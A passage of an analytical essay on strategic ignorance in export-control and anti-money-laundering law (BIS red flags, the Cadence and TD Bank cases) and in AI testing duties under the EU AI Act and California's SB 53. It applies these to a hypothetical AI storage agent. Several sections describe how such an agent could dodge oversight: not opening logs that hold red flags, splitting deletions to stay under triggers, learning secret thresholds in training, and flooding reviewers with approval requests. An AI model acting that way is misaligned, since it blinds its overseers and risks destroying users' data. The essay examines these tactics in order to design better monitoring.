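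The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls to keep goods with military uses away from certain buyers. Some sales need a licence because of what the item is and where it is going. Others need one only if the exporter knows about a forbidden use, such as a chemical weapons programme. This second kind of rule gives exporters a reason not to ask how buyers will use their products.

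### What counts as knowledge

The Export Administration Regulations define knowledge broadly enough to remove some of that incentive. An exporter knows of a circumstance if it is certain that the circumstance exists or has "an awareness of a high probability" that it does. Officials can infer this awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning facts.

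Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, trace the wording to a 1988 change in the American law against bribing foreign officials, where it helps prosecutors pursue bribes paid through middlemen. In one such case, the defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state and that privatisations there were especially prone to it. He also knew of press reports about his partner's past conduct and had put shell companies between them. Together, these facts were enough to show that he was aware of a high probability of bribery.

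Wilful avoidance is evidence of awareness under this definition, which is close to what Justice Kennedy suggested in *Global-Tech*. The definition also lists "reason to know" as another way of saying "know". Under it, an exporter has reason to know only if officials can show or infer that it was aware of a high probability. That is narrower than the reason-to-know standard in the previous section, which ignores what the actor believed. American rules can separate the two. The Treasury Department's *Knowledge* (2024), a definition in its rules on foreign investment, lists reason to know separately from awareness of a high probability.

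### The duty to clear a red flag

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the "Know Your Customer" guidance, explains how exporters should behave under this definition. The exporter first checks whether anything about the sale is abnormal. Its examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who turns down routine installation, and a freight company named as the final destination.

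If the exporter finds no red flag in the information it receives, it has no general duty to verify what the customer says. If it finds one, it must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and then review all the information again. It may ship if the answers explain the red flag. If they don't, it should drop the sale or send BIS everything relevant, for example in a licence application, and wait. An exporter that goes ahead with an unexplained red flag risks being found to have had the knowledge that makes the export a violation.

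The guidance also bans self-blinding: "Do not cut off the flow of information that comes to your firm". A company must not tell its sales staff to stop customers from discussing how they will use the product. A policy of avoiding bad news does not protect a company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a harsher penalty. Even failing to set up procedures for bringing employees' suspicions to senior managers could count as self-blinding.

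The ban protects information that would have reached the exporter anyway, but it applies much less to information the exporter would have had to seek out. An exporter that asks few questions in the normal course of business can therefore continue to do so.

### The 2004 proposal

In October 2004, BIS tried to move closer to an objective standard. Its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* proposed that an exporter should count as knowing a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would conclude that the fact was more likely than not to be true. It also proposed raising the number of listed red flags from 12 to 23. BIS described the new definition as a clarification that wouldn't change what companies had to do.

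Few of the companies and lawyers who responded agreed. In BIS's *Record of Comments*, one consultant wrote that most people would take "more likely than not" to mean at least 51%, and "high probability" to mean perhaps 80% or more. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of trade associations, argued that a reasonable-person test would treat mere negligence as knowledge. It also objected to a new red flag for customers with dealings in countries under US embargo, since nearly every significant foreign customer had such dealings, and warned that red flags would become meaningless if everything counted as one.

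The American Bar Association's international law section noticed that the proposal dropped the phrase about red flags in "information that comes to your firm", a smaller change that matters more for strategic ignorance. The lawyers asked whether an exporter would now have to search each new customer's entire website for warning signs, or could still wait for them to turn up. BIS officials told them informally that they had intended no such change. But a duty to respond to red flags is much weaker than a duty to search for them, because it lets an actor avoid situations where red flags are likely to appear.

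The proposal also included a safe harbour, a set of steps that protects anyone who follows them from liability. An exporter would check the parties against government lists, resolve any red flags and report to BIS how it had done so. If BIS agreed, or said that it would not respond, the reasonable-person test could no longer be used to show that the exporter had known. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days, and the exporter could not apply for a licence for the same sale in the meantime. Several commenters said they would skip the safe harbour and apply for a licence instead.

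BIS (2006) withdrew the whole proposal on 18 October 2006. It had received 18 comments and concluded that the changes would neither clarify the public's responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective. The definition of knowledge still refers to a high probability and has no reasonable-person test.

### How a safe harbour changes the incentive

A safe harbour rewards actors for inquiring, but it also lets them stop once they have done the minimum it requires. Sun Microsystems and two technology trade groups asked BIS for a simpler version for low-level goods. Exporters would only have to check the customer against government lists. They would not have to report or inquire further, and would lose protection only if they actually knew of a problem. That may well be the right amount of effort for goods such as computer cables.

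It works less well where the possible loss is large. Suppose the storage agent's operator offers a safe harbour to any agent that consults a list of protected volumes. Consulting the list is free, but the list names only a quarter of the volumes in use. An agent that deletes everything not on the list gets 0.975 × 10 = 9.75. In the table, r is again the probability that a reviewer finds, after a bad deletion, that the agent had reason to know.

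| Plan | Worth to the agent if r = 0.05 | Worth to the agent if r = 0.5 | Worth to everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip all checks and delete | 9 | 0 | −40 |
| Run the full check | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Consult only the list, with a safe harbour | 9.75 | 9.75 | −27.75 |

When reviewers rarely prove anything, the agent would skip every check without the safe harbour, so adding it raises the total from −40 to −27.75. When reviewers are good at their job, the agent would run the full check without the safe harbour, so adding it lowers the total from 8 to −27.75. An operator with weak enforcement therefore gains from even a poor safe harbour, while one with strong enforcement should offer protection only for a check that finds nearly all the live volumes.

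Under the 2004 proposal, BIS would not have protected an exporter that already thought a violation more likely than not. The Bar Association's lawyers, commenting on the proposal, wanted to include such exporters because they were the ones with something useful to report. An AI agent likewise has a reason to hide a suspicion if admitting it means losing protection.

The other lesson is that warning only one competitor can put it at a disadvantage. If BIS told one exporter that a customer was suspect, that exporter would lose the sale, while rivals that had asked nothing could keep selling. The Industry Coalition said this would "punish the vigilant while rewarding the indifferent", and wanted BIS to publish the customer's name. An operator running many agents can similarly share one agent's discovery of a live volume with all the others, so that a less careful agent doesn't earn the 10 that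 the careful one gave up.

### Red flags for advanced chips

BIS has added ten red flags since December 2024, mostly to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. Several concern buyers connected to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified American goods. A supplier should be suspicious if a new customer shares senior managers with a listed company, or asks for a part designed for a former customer that BIS has since listed. Another red flag is a chip factory with a bridge or tunnel to a building that makes more advanced chips. Under one added in January 2025, cloud companies that help train certain AI models for foreign customers should ask whether the customer plans to export the model.

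The red flag added in September 2025 is unusual because it requires the exporter to establish a specific fact. An exporter that knows a foreign party has owners on the Entity List must determine what percentage they own. If it can't, it must get a licence wherever the rules would require one for those owners. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends this red flag until 10 January 2027.

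In two of the December 2024 red flags, the warning sign is missing information. One applies when a supplier receives an order for chip-making equipment from a distributor that has no factory, so the supplier can't tell who will use it. The other applies when the supplier is unsure whether an item ever had the licence it needed. In both cases the supplier must settle the question before going ahead, so it gains nothing by remaining unsure.

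An older red flag on the same list comes with a simple check that is hard to abuse. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may need to know whether a chip has more than 50 billion transistors. It can multiply the chip's area by the transistor density its process allows, which may give a number well above the true count. If even that number is below the limit, the foundry can stop there. Otherwise, it can use design software to make a closer estimate. A safe harbour for a rough check makes sense when nearly all of the check's errors are false alarms, unlike the list of protected volumes, whose errors are all misses.

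In May 2025 BIS published further guidance on chips, which according to Kharon included a checklist of 11 red flags and seven due-diligence steps. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that an accompanying statement on AI training again warned companies against self-blinding. But smugglers were trying to hide red flags. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) describe an American operation in December 2025 against a network responsible for at least $160 million in chip exports to mainland China and Hong Kong, one of several cases involving front companies or intermediaries in third countries.

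BIS has since relied less on what exporters notice. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS cited the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also gives some chip makers fewer ways to rebut a presumption that a chip is subject to the strictest controls. Under such a presumption, a company that doesn't know must assume the strictest controls apply, so finding out can only help it.

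### Two companies that did not look

In the clearest recent case of ignored warning signs, Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, settled in July 2025 for about $140 million. One of its Chinese customers, CSCC, was an alias for a military university on the Entity List. According to Mondaq, a senior company lawyer helped the sales team transfer CSCC's rights to a second customer, Phytium, and instructed that all the email addresses be Phytium's. Another employee called the two "the same customer". Cadence had obtained a letter of assurance from CSCC and later got end-use certificates from Phytium, but these documents didn't protect it. Obtaining them was close to a sham inquiry, since Cadence's own staff had better evidence about the customers than the customers' promises provided.

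The second company, Coastal, looks more like one that never thought to ask. The small American manufacturer sold about $400,000 worth of brushes for chip-making to two listed Chinese companies between May 2021 and May 2024, in 18 transactions through distributors. It had no formal compliance programme and said it didn't know it needed a licence. Its ignorance did not excuse it, but has so far cost it little. KPMG (2026) reports a penalty of $1.7 million, all of it suspended for a year, after which BIS will waive it if Coastal commits no further violations. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) attributes the suspension to Coastal's limited ability to pay. Coastal must also train its staff and audit its exports.

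The law limits how much BIS can fine even large companies. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over shipments of chip-making equipment to a listed Chinese company. BIS described this as twice the value of the transactions and the legal maximum. (Small sales have a fixed maximum per violation instead, which is why Coastal's penalty could be four times its sales.) Suppose a seller makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of a large sale. If the sale is illegal, inquiring costs the seller those 40 cents, while not inquiring costs it, on average, $2 multiplied by the chance of a penalty. Even a free inquiry is therefore worth making only if that chance is above 20%, and BIS cannot make up for a low chance of detection by fining more.

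According to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, the settlement also includes a three-year suspended order that could take away Applied Materials' export rights if it breaks the terms. For a company that depends on exports, that threat could matter more than the fine.

### Choosing the trigger for an AI agent

Many export red flags have equivalents for the storage agent. An order that doesn't fit the customer's business is like a request to remove "unused" volumes that are still growing. Other warning signs might be a recent read or write, an owner who hasn't agreed to the deletion, or a sudden change of instructions. The most useful idea to borrow is probably that missing information can be a red flag. If a volume has no usage record, or the agent lacks permission to open it, the agent should have to resolve the problem before deleting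 anything.

Some warning signs make poor triggers. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Calibrating the Crosshairs* (2024), written for banks that handle payments for exports, suggests asking whether the firm has the data to see a red flag, whether it should have the data if it doesn't, and how distinctive the sign is. One official red flag concerns payments for military or dual-use goods by companies set up in certain countries after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A bank rarely knows what a wire transfer is for, so an automatic search would pick out huge numbers of harmless companies. An analyst already investigating one company can still use the sign. Similarly, a volume's large size is a poor reason to stop every deletion, but it is a good reason to look harder once something else seems wrong.

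Someone or something then has to detect the red flag. If the agent does this, self-blinding becomes easy. Suppose the activity log for a group of volumes opens with a red flag, a note that some unspecified volumes still receive traffic. A reviewer investigates half of all bad deletions and, if the agent read the note, always finds that it had reason to know. So r is 0.5, skipping the check is worth 10 − 20 × 0.5 = 0, and the agent prefers to check, which is worth 8.

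If the agent never opens the log, the reviewer has to show that it should have, and perhaps succeeds in only one investigation out of ten. That lowers r to 0.05. Skipping the check is then worth 9 to the agent, compared with 8 for checking, so the agent does better by staying ignorant, and the total for everyone falls from 8 to −40. To bring r back above 0.1 and restore the incentive to check, the reviewer must treat the unopened log as if the agent had read it in more than one investigation out of five.

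A ban on self-blinding requires some idea of what the agent would normally have read. Sales staff normally talk to customers, so an order to stop them stands out. An AI agent has no normal course of business, because its developer and its training determine which files it opens. An operator could create a baseline by running the agent on the same tasks with and without a duty attached to a log. If the agent opens the log in 80% of runs without the duty and 30% with it, it has learned in training to avoid the duty, whatever reasons it writes down.

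Taking detection away from the agent is safer. When a delete command arrives, the storage system can check when the volume was last used and refuse the command if it was active in the past 90 days. The agent then can't miss the red flag by not opening a file. But fixed software finds only what its designers thought of. Torres Trade Law describes a case in which BIS alleged that an affiliate of Teledyne, a technology company, shipped thermal cameras to a listed address eight times in 2024. BIS had begun listing addresses without names that June, so software that compared only names would have missed the shipments.

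Dividing the work among agents can also keep red flags away from the agent that deletes, for example if a different agent reads users' complaints. Under BIS's guidance, an employee's knowledge can count as the company's, although Export Law Blog notes that the definition of knowledge doesn't settle when a company knows something. Sun Microsystems complained in 2004 that it would be daunting to combine what thousands of employees in 90 or more countries had learned. That objection is much weaker for AI agents because an operator can search their logs in seconds. An operator can reasonably treat anything one agent on a task has read as known to all of them.

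The agent could also split up the deletion itself, as some bank customers do with large cash deposits. It might delete many small volumes instead of one large one, or avoid the delete command by overwriting the data or shortening its retention period. A trigger should therefore depend on the result, such as the total amount of unrecoverable data, rather than the name or size of a single command.

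Even an agent that reads every log and obeys every red flag can do a lot of damage if the red flags are incomplete. Suppose they appear on a share s of the live volumes and on none of the unused ones, and the agent deletes everything without a red flag. The total for everyone is then

10 × (1 − 0.1s) − 500 × 0.1 × (1 − s) = −40 + 49s.

If the red flags cover 60% of live volumes, the total is −10.6. They must cover about 82% for the agent to do better than leaving every volume alone, and about 98% for it to do as well as checking every volume.

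Exporters have good reason to inquire only when something looks wrong, because inquiries take staff time and delay sales. An AI agent's checks are often much cheaper. If red flags covered 90% of live volumes, checking only when one appeared would be worth 4.1 in total, and checking everything would be worth more unless each check cost at least 4.9.

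## Requiring constant monitoring, as money-laundering law does

If an AI agent can run checks with little effort, its operator may not need to wait for a red flag before requiring one. American banks already have a duty of this kind. They must monitor constantly for money laundering, even when nothing seems wrong, whereas an American exporter can ship goods if it notices nothing odd about the sale. A bank with an inadequate monitoring programme breaches the duty even if no criminal ever uses the bank.

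The duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law that Congress has extended several times. A bank's programme must include internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent testing and ongoing checks on customers. At a large bank, software does most of the monitoring, raising an alert when a transaction matches one of a set of rules. An analyst then decides whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

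### What a bank must report

Under the federal regulation 31 CFR 1020.320, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, among other grounds. Suspicion is a much lower bar than the awareness of a high probability that export law requires. "Reason to suspect" also covers a bank that suspected nothing but should have.

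Section 330 of the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 applies a similar standard to individuals. People who work in banks and other regulated businesses commit a crime if they fail to report money laundering that they know of, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A clerk who never wondered where a customer's money came from can be guilty if a reasonable clerk would have wondered. An employee who neither knew nor suspected has a defence if the employer didn't provide the required training, but the employer has then breached separate regulations that require it.

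Neither reporting standard removes a bank's incentive to stay ignorant, because what the bank has reason to suspect depends largely on the facts it has. Section 330 applies only to information a person receives in the course of regulated business. A bank that screened nothing would have fewer grounds for suspicion and so fewer reports to file. The duty to run a monitoring programme counters this incentive by making the failure to monitor a breach in itself.

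This matters most when harm is rare. Suppose the chance that the storage agent's volumes are in use is one in 10,000. Deleting without a check is worth 10 to the agent, and checking is worth about 9. A penalty of 200 that applies only after a bad deletion lowers the value of skipping the check by at most 0.02, which is too little to change the agent's choice, even if the reviewer can always prove that the agent had reason to know. If the same penalty applies to every skipped check the operator catches, catching a little over one in 200 is enough to make checking the better choice. The agent will then run whatever the operator counts as a check, so the penalty's effect depends on how the operator defines one.

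### What TD Bank left out

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a qualified officer, written policies and monitoring software. Its main failure was the software's limited coverage. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty, traces the problem to 2008, when the bank began to limit what it screened. After about 2011 the software excluded all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries most American wages and bill payments), most cheques, and transfers between accounts at the bank. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* describes the clearing-house and cheque exclusions as intentional.

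Between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024, the bank failed to monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth more than $18.3 trillion, or 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value. Many were low-risk, but the bank had not systematically reviewed which transactions it excluded from monitoring since 2008. In 2012 it raised its own risk rating for clearing-house transfers to medium, largely because it wasn't monitoring them. Staff proposed new rules to cover these transfers, but an executive rejected them. Another employee raised the gap in 2019 and 2020, also without success.

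Some of the monitoring that did exist was a sham inquiry that could not have worked. In 2017 the bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, but it screened none of the payments for almost three years. In August 2020 it added Zelle to two existing rules designed for wire transfers, which raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 over 30 days, so the rules targeted activity that, according to the Department of Justice, "effectively could not occur". In 2021, executives told the bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that they were monitoring Zelle with those rules.

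The bank had also switched off several rules that flagged large cash deposits by businesses in about 2011, intending to adjust them and turn them back on. They stayed off until late 2022. While they were off, Da Ying Sze, who ran a money-laundering network, moved about $474 million through the bank with his associates. He sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day, using accounts in other people's names, and gave bank employees over $57,000 in gift cards. A second network, which claimed to trade in jewellery and precious metals, moved about $123 million. One of the disabled rules would have raised about 161 alerts on that network's main account and 271 on accounts that Sze's network controlled.

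A third scheme moved money to Colombia through cash machines, and five bank employees helped launder about $39 million of it. In total, the three networks moved more than $670 million through the bank.

The bank and its American parent company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2024. The bank admitted conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate programme, to fail to file accurate reports of cash transactions, and to launder money. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), they agreed to a fine of $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of $452 million, and must pay for an independent monitor for three years. Separate settlements with FinCEN, the OCC and the Federal Reserve brought the total to about $3 billion, and the OCC capped the size of the bank's American business. In 2013, the OCC and FinCEN had fined the bank only $37.5 million over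 earlier failures, and it then added no new monitoring rules for years.

### Strategic ignorance or thrift?

There is a lot of evidence that the bank was trying to save money. Senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which was supposed to keep each department's budget the same from year to year. The bank spent less on its American anti-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26%. When managers listed opportunities to cut expenses, they included monitoring projects they could postpone.

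The bank sometimes received bad news and did not act on it. In 2019 its own analysts described the suspicious withdrawals in Colombia and recommended looking for employees who were involved. Senior anti-laundering executives received the analysis, but the bank adopted none of its recommendations over the next eighteen months. It dropped the proposed changes to branch policy partly because they might inconvenience customers. Some of the ignorance was plain inattention. One executive regularly received reports in 2020 that singled out Sze's network, but didn't read them carefully because she wrongly assumed that colleagues were getting them too.

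Other decisions look more strategic. The team that handled branch employees' internal reports about worrying customers was short of staff. In August 2020 a manager let the team tell branches to stop reporting particular customers unless their behaviour changed or continued beyond 60 days. The team then told branches that they need not report Sze's network again. The bank was refusing information it already received because dealing with it took work. For transactions with risky countries, executives approved changes to alert thresholds only if they would reduce false alarms or have no effect.

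The bank probably wanted mainly to save money, but part of the saving came from not having to follow up on alerts. Each alert needs a review, which may lead to a report and then to the loss of a customer. Cheaper software would help a bank deterred by the cost of monitoring, but it would do little for one that wants to avoid the work that follows an alert.

Prosecutors didn't have to separate the two motives. To show that the bank wilfully failed to maintain a programme, they had to prove that it knew about the gaps in its monitoring, but not that it knew about the laundering. Budgets, emails and a list of disabled rules are much better evidence of whether a bank knew about such gaps than of what an executive privately suspected about a customer.

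### Splitting deposits

Banks must also report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they suspect anything. This rule leaves little room for strategic ignorance because it requires no judgement, but customers know the threshold. Someone with $27,000 in cash can avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days, a crime called structuring.

The legal definition is deliberately wide, so a customer can't escape it by choosing smaller amounts. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that it covers cash transactions of any amount, on one or more days and at one or more institutions, if the purpose is to evade a report. But a bank can see only the amounts and has to infer the purpose. A restaurant's deposit of $9,500 after a busy Saturday looks much like a launderer's. FinCEN says that deposits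 near $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a suspicious activity report.

Another response is to lower the reporting threshold. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes an order, renewed in September 2026, that requires money-transfer and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. Splitting transactions to avoid a report then takes more work, but businesses also file more reports on honest customers.

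Sze didn't need to split his deposits. The bank filed reports on them, but in 564 cases, covering about $413 million, it failed to name him as the person handing over the cash. The bank's form filled in the account holder's details automatically, and employees often didn't change them. A fixed threshold ensures that a report is filed, but someone still has to check that it is accurate.

An AI agent may be harder to stop than a human depositor. Even if its operator keeps the threshold secret, an agent in training can learn the threshold from the deletions that lower its reward. Adding up deletions over time and across agents helps, as long as no agent can reset the total.

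### Reporting everything

A bank that fears a penalty for missing laundering can also protect itself by reporting far too much. The economist Előd Takáts models this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In the model, a bank has to monitor transactions and decide which to report. It is never certain which ones involve laundering, and the government can't verify what the bank believed. The government therefore fines the bank when an unreported transaction turns out to be laundering. If the fine is too high, the bank reports even transactions it considers almost certainly innocent, and its reports no longer help investigators find the laundering.

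In an invented example, a bank handles 1,000 payments, ten of which involve laundering. Each report costs the bank 1 to file. Examining all the payments costs 500 and identifies 50 suspicious ones, including nine of the ten that involve laundering. The table shows how the bank's total cost depends on the average fine it expects for each laundering payment it doesn't report.

| Plan | Expected fine of 50 | Expected fine of 200 | Expected fine of 1,000 |
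|---|---|---|---|
| Examine nothing and report nothing | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Examine everything and report 50 payments | 600 | 750 | 1,550 |
| Examine nothing and report everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A small fine leads the bank to ignore laundering, and a moderate one makes it examine its payments. A large fine makes it stop examining them, because it can avoid the fine by reporting every payment. If investigators have time to read 50 reports, they will find nine laundering payments if the bank has examined its payments, but an average of only 0.5 if it hasn't. Over-reporting can therefore also be a form of strategic ignorance, because the bank passes on every payment without learning which ones are suspicious.

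Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of 1 per report raises the cost of reporting everything to 2,000. Examining the payments then costs 1,600 even with the fine of 1,000, so the bank goes back to examining them.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports for that year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Businesses also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. These totals don't show how many reports were defensive, since crime and the number of payments may also have grown. Investigators do use the reports. Of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in 2025, 88.6% had at least one filing linked to the main subject, but only 11.7% began with a filing, so the reports seem to help existing investigations more often than they start new ones.

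FinCEN's 2025 guidance is meant to reduce the pressure to over-report. Banks don't have to review a customer separately after filing a report, or record why they decided not to file one. Not having to explain these decisions makes it easier to leave an innocent customer unreported, but anyone who later checks a random sample of unreported cases may find no record of the bank's reasoning.

Over-reporting could easily be worse with AI agents. Writing a warning takes an agent almost no effort, so an agent penalised for unflagged damage will ask a human to approve every deletion. The human will soon start approving the requests without reading them. An operator could limit how many requests an agent may send, or deduct a little reward for each unnecessary one. But if the deduction is too large, the agent will stop reporting real dangers.

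### The 2026 proposal

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a major change to the rules for monitoring programmes, replacing a 2024 proposal. The new rule would explicitly require financial institutions to assess and document their money-laundering risks, and to update the assessment promptly when they know, or have reason to know, of a change that significantly affects those risks (FinCEN, 2026). A programme would count as effective if the institution had established it properly and put it into practice "in all material respects".

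Regulators could still act freely against a bank that failed to establish a proper programme. Once a bank had established one, they could take major action over how it was run only if the failures were significant or systemic. They would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking a significant supervisory action. The proposal still requires independent testing, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, but limits how far auditors can second-guess the design of the bank's programme.

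FinCEN argues that banks understand their customers and risks better than the government does, and that examiners have paid too much attention to paperwork. Its one-page summary describes the aim as a move away from a "check-the-box" exercise. The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, given that the system produces millions of reports. FinCEN also says it will not accept "paper programs" that look compliant but don't detect laundering.

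Still, the proposal gives a bank some reason to keep its risk assessment favourable. Examiners would ask whether the bank spends its money in line with the risks it has identified, so a bank that rates a product as low-risk can justify spending little on monitoring it. FinCEN gives the example of a bank that does nothing after its own tests show that a new type of customer is high-risk. That bank's programme would not be reasonably designed, but a bank can avoid this problem by testing less thoroughly. The duty to update the assessment when the bank has reason to know of a change offers some protection, if examiners can look beyond the bank's own documents.

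TD Bank would probably still have broken the proposed rules, since it knew its monitoring system left out most transactions and it failed to update the system. A bank that had excluded the same transactions after a confident but shallow risk assessment might be harder to challenge.

The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. According to K2 Integrity (2026), the rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues the final version, so banks are unlikely to have to follow it before late 2027. Meanwhile, the United States is under pressure to do more. In *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, Appel (2026) reports that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards, and two other bodies have found American efforts against money laundering inadequate.

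### Who should set an AI agent's coverage

TD Bank decided which transactions to monitor, paid for the monitoring and described it to its regulator. An AI agent that chooses which of its own actions to log is in the same position, and so is a product team that must pay for monitoring its agent out of a fixed budget. The storage system, or a separate team with its own budget, should determine what information the monitor receives.

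Outsiders do know less about the work, as FinCEN points out about banks. One compromise is to let the product team suggest what should count as suspicious, but require outside approval to exclude any type of action from monitoring. Each exclusion should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year. TD Bank's exclusions lasted more than a decade, partly because nobody had to renew them. Similarly, an agent shouldn't be able to use a new way of deleting data until the monitor covers it. TD Bank began screening Zelle only years after launching it.

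The operator can measure coverage without knowing whether any particular action was dangerous, by comparing the number of actions the monitor examined with the number the storage system carried out. The records used for this should be ones the agent can't edit. The operator should also weight the actions by how much damage they could do. Suppose an agent deletes 920 scratch files, with a possible loss of at most 1 each, and 80 storage volumes, with a possible loss of 500 each. A monitor that examines only the scratch files covers 92% of the deletions but about 2% of the possible loss.

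Even full coverage achieves little if the monitor's rules can't detect anything. TD Bank practically stopped testing its alert thresholds in 2018, and over the next four years it tested only one of about 40 rules. Testing with a realistic suspicious Zelle payment would have exposed the bank's two useless rules on the day it introduced them. An operator can similarly test each of its monitor's rules with a simulated dangerous deletion and see whether the rule raises an alert.

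## Requiring AI developers to assess their own models

Since August 2025, European law has required the developers of the most capable AI models to look for dangers in them. A developer can breach this duty before any harm occurs, just as a bank can by failing to monitor its payments. Laws in California and New York cover many of the same companies but mostly require them to publish what they do.

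A duty to disclose requires a developer only to pass on information it has, so a developer that never checks whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon may comply fully. It would still breach a duty to test, which requires developers to produce information about a risk.

### The European duty to test

*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the European market. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.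 The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The article leaves most of the detail to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying with the article.

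Under the Code, a developer carries out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; humans losing control of the model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other risks and include open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, which gives the assessment an advantage over a fixed list of red flags. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training.

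The developer must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it doesn't have to use numbers. It can give an estimate such as "moderate", or "unlikely" paired with "high impact". Words like these can cover very different risks. Suppose a developer thinks it unlikely that its model will contribute to €10 billion of damage. The expected loss is €100 million if "unlikely" means one chance in 100, but only €1 million if it means one in 10,000.

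The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it also decides what level of risk is acceptable. The Code requires it to define measurable levels of risk, justify them and add a safety margin. The margin should allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators assess the model, unless the developer has shown that it is about as safe as an existing model or couldn't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business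 days. This weakens the incentive to stay ignorant, because a developer gains little by avoiding a discovery that someone else will probably publish soon.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, receives a report with the results of all relevant tests and the developer's reasons for going ahead. The public gets at most a summary without the sensitive details. This avoids much of the problem that Polinsky and Shavell found with forced disclosure, because the developer has to test whether or not it expects good results, and it shows the worst results mainly to a regulator.

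Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. A developer therefore can't escape a fine simply because it didn't realise that its tests were inadequate. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing it access to a model.

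### Publishing and keeping promises in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the official digest on CalMatters. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

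The framework must describe how the developer sets its thresholds, tests its models against them and uses third parties. SB 53 doesn't specify the tests or thresholds, or require any third party to take part. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the assessments it made under its framework, including the results. It must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, so a developer that has made no such assessment seems to have nothing to send.

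SB 53 creates an indirect duty to test. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a published promise to run a test becomes a legal obligation. But a developer that wants to avoid learning about a risk can promise less testing. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Calling an untested model safe might break this rule, but saying nothing about its safety would not.

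The findings of *California SB 53* (2025) state that the Legislature intended to create more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

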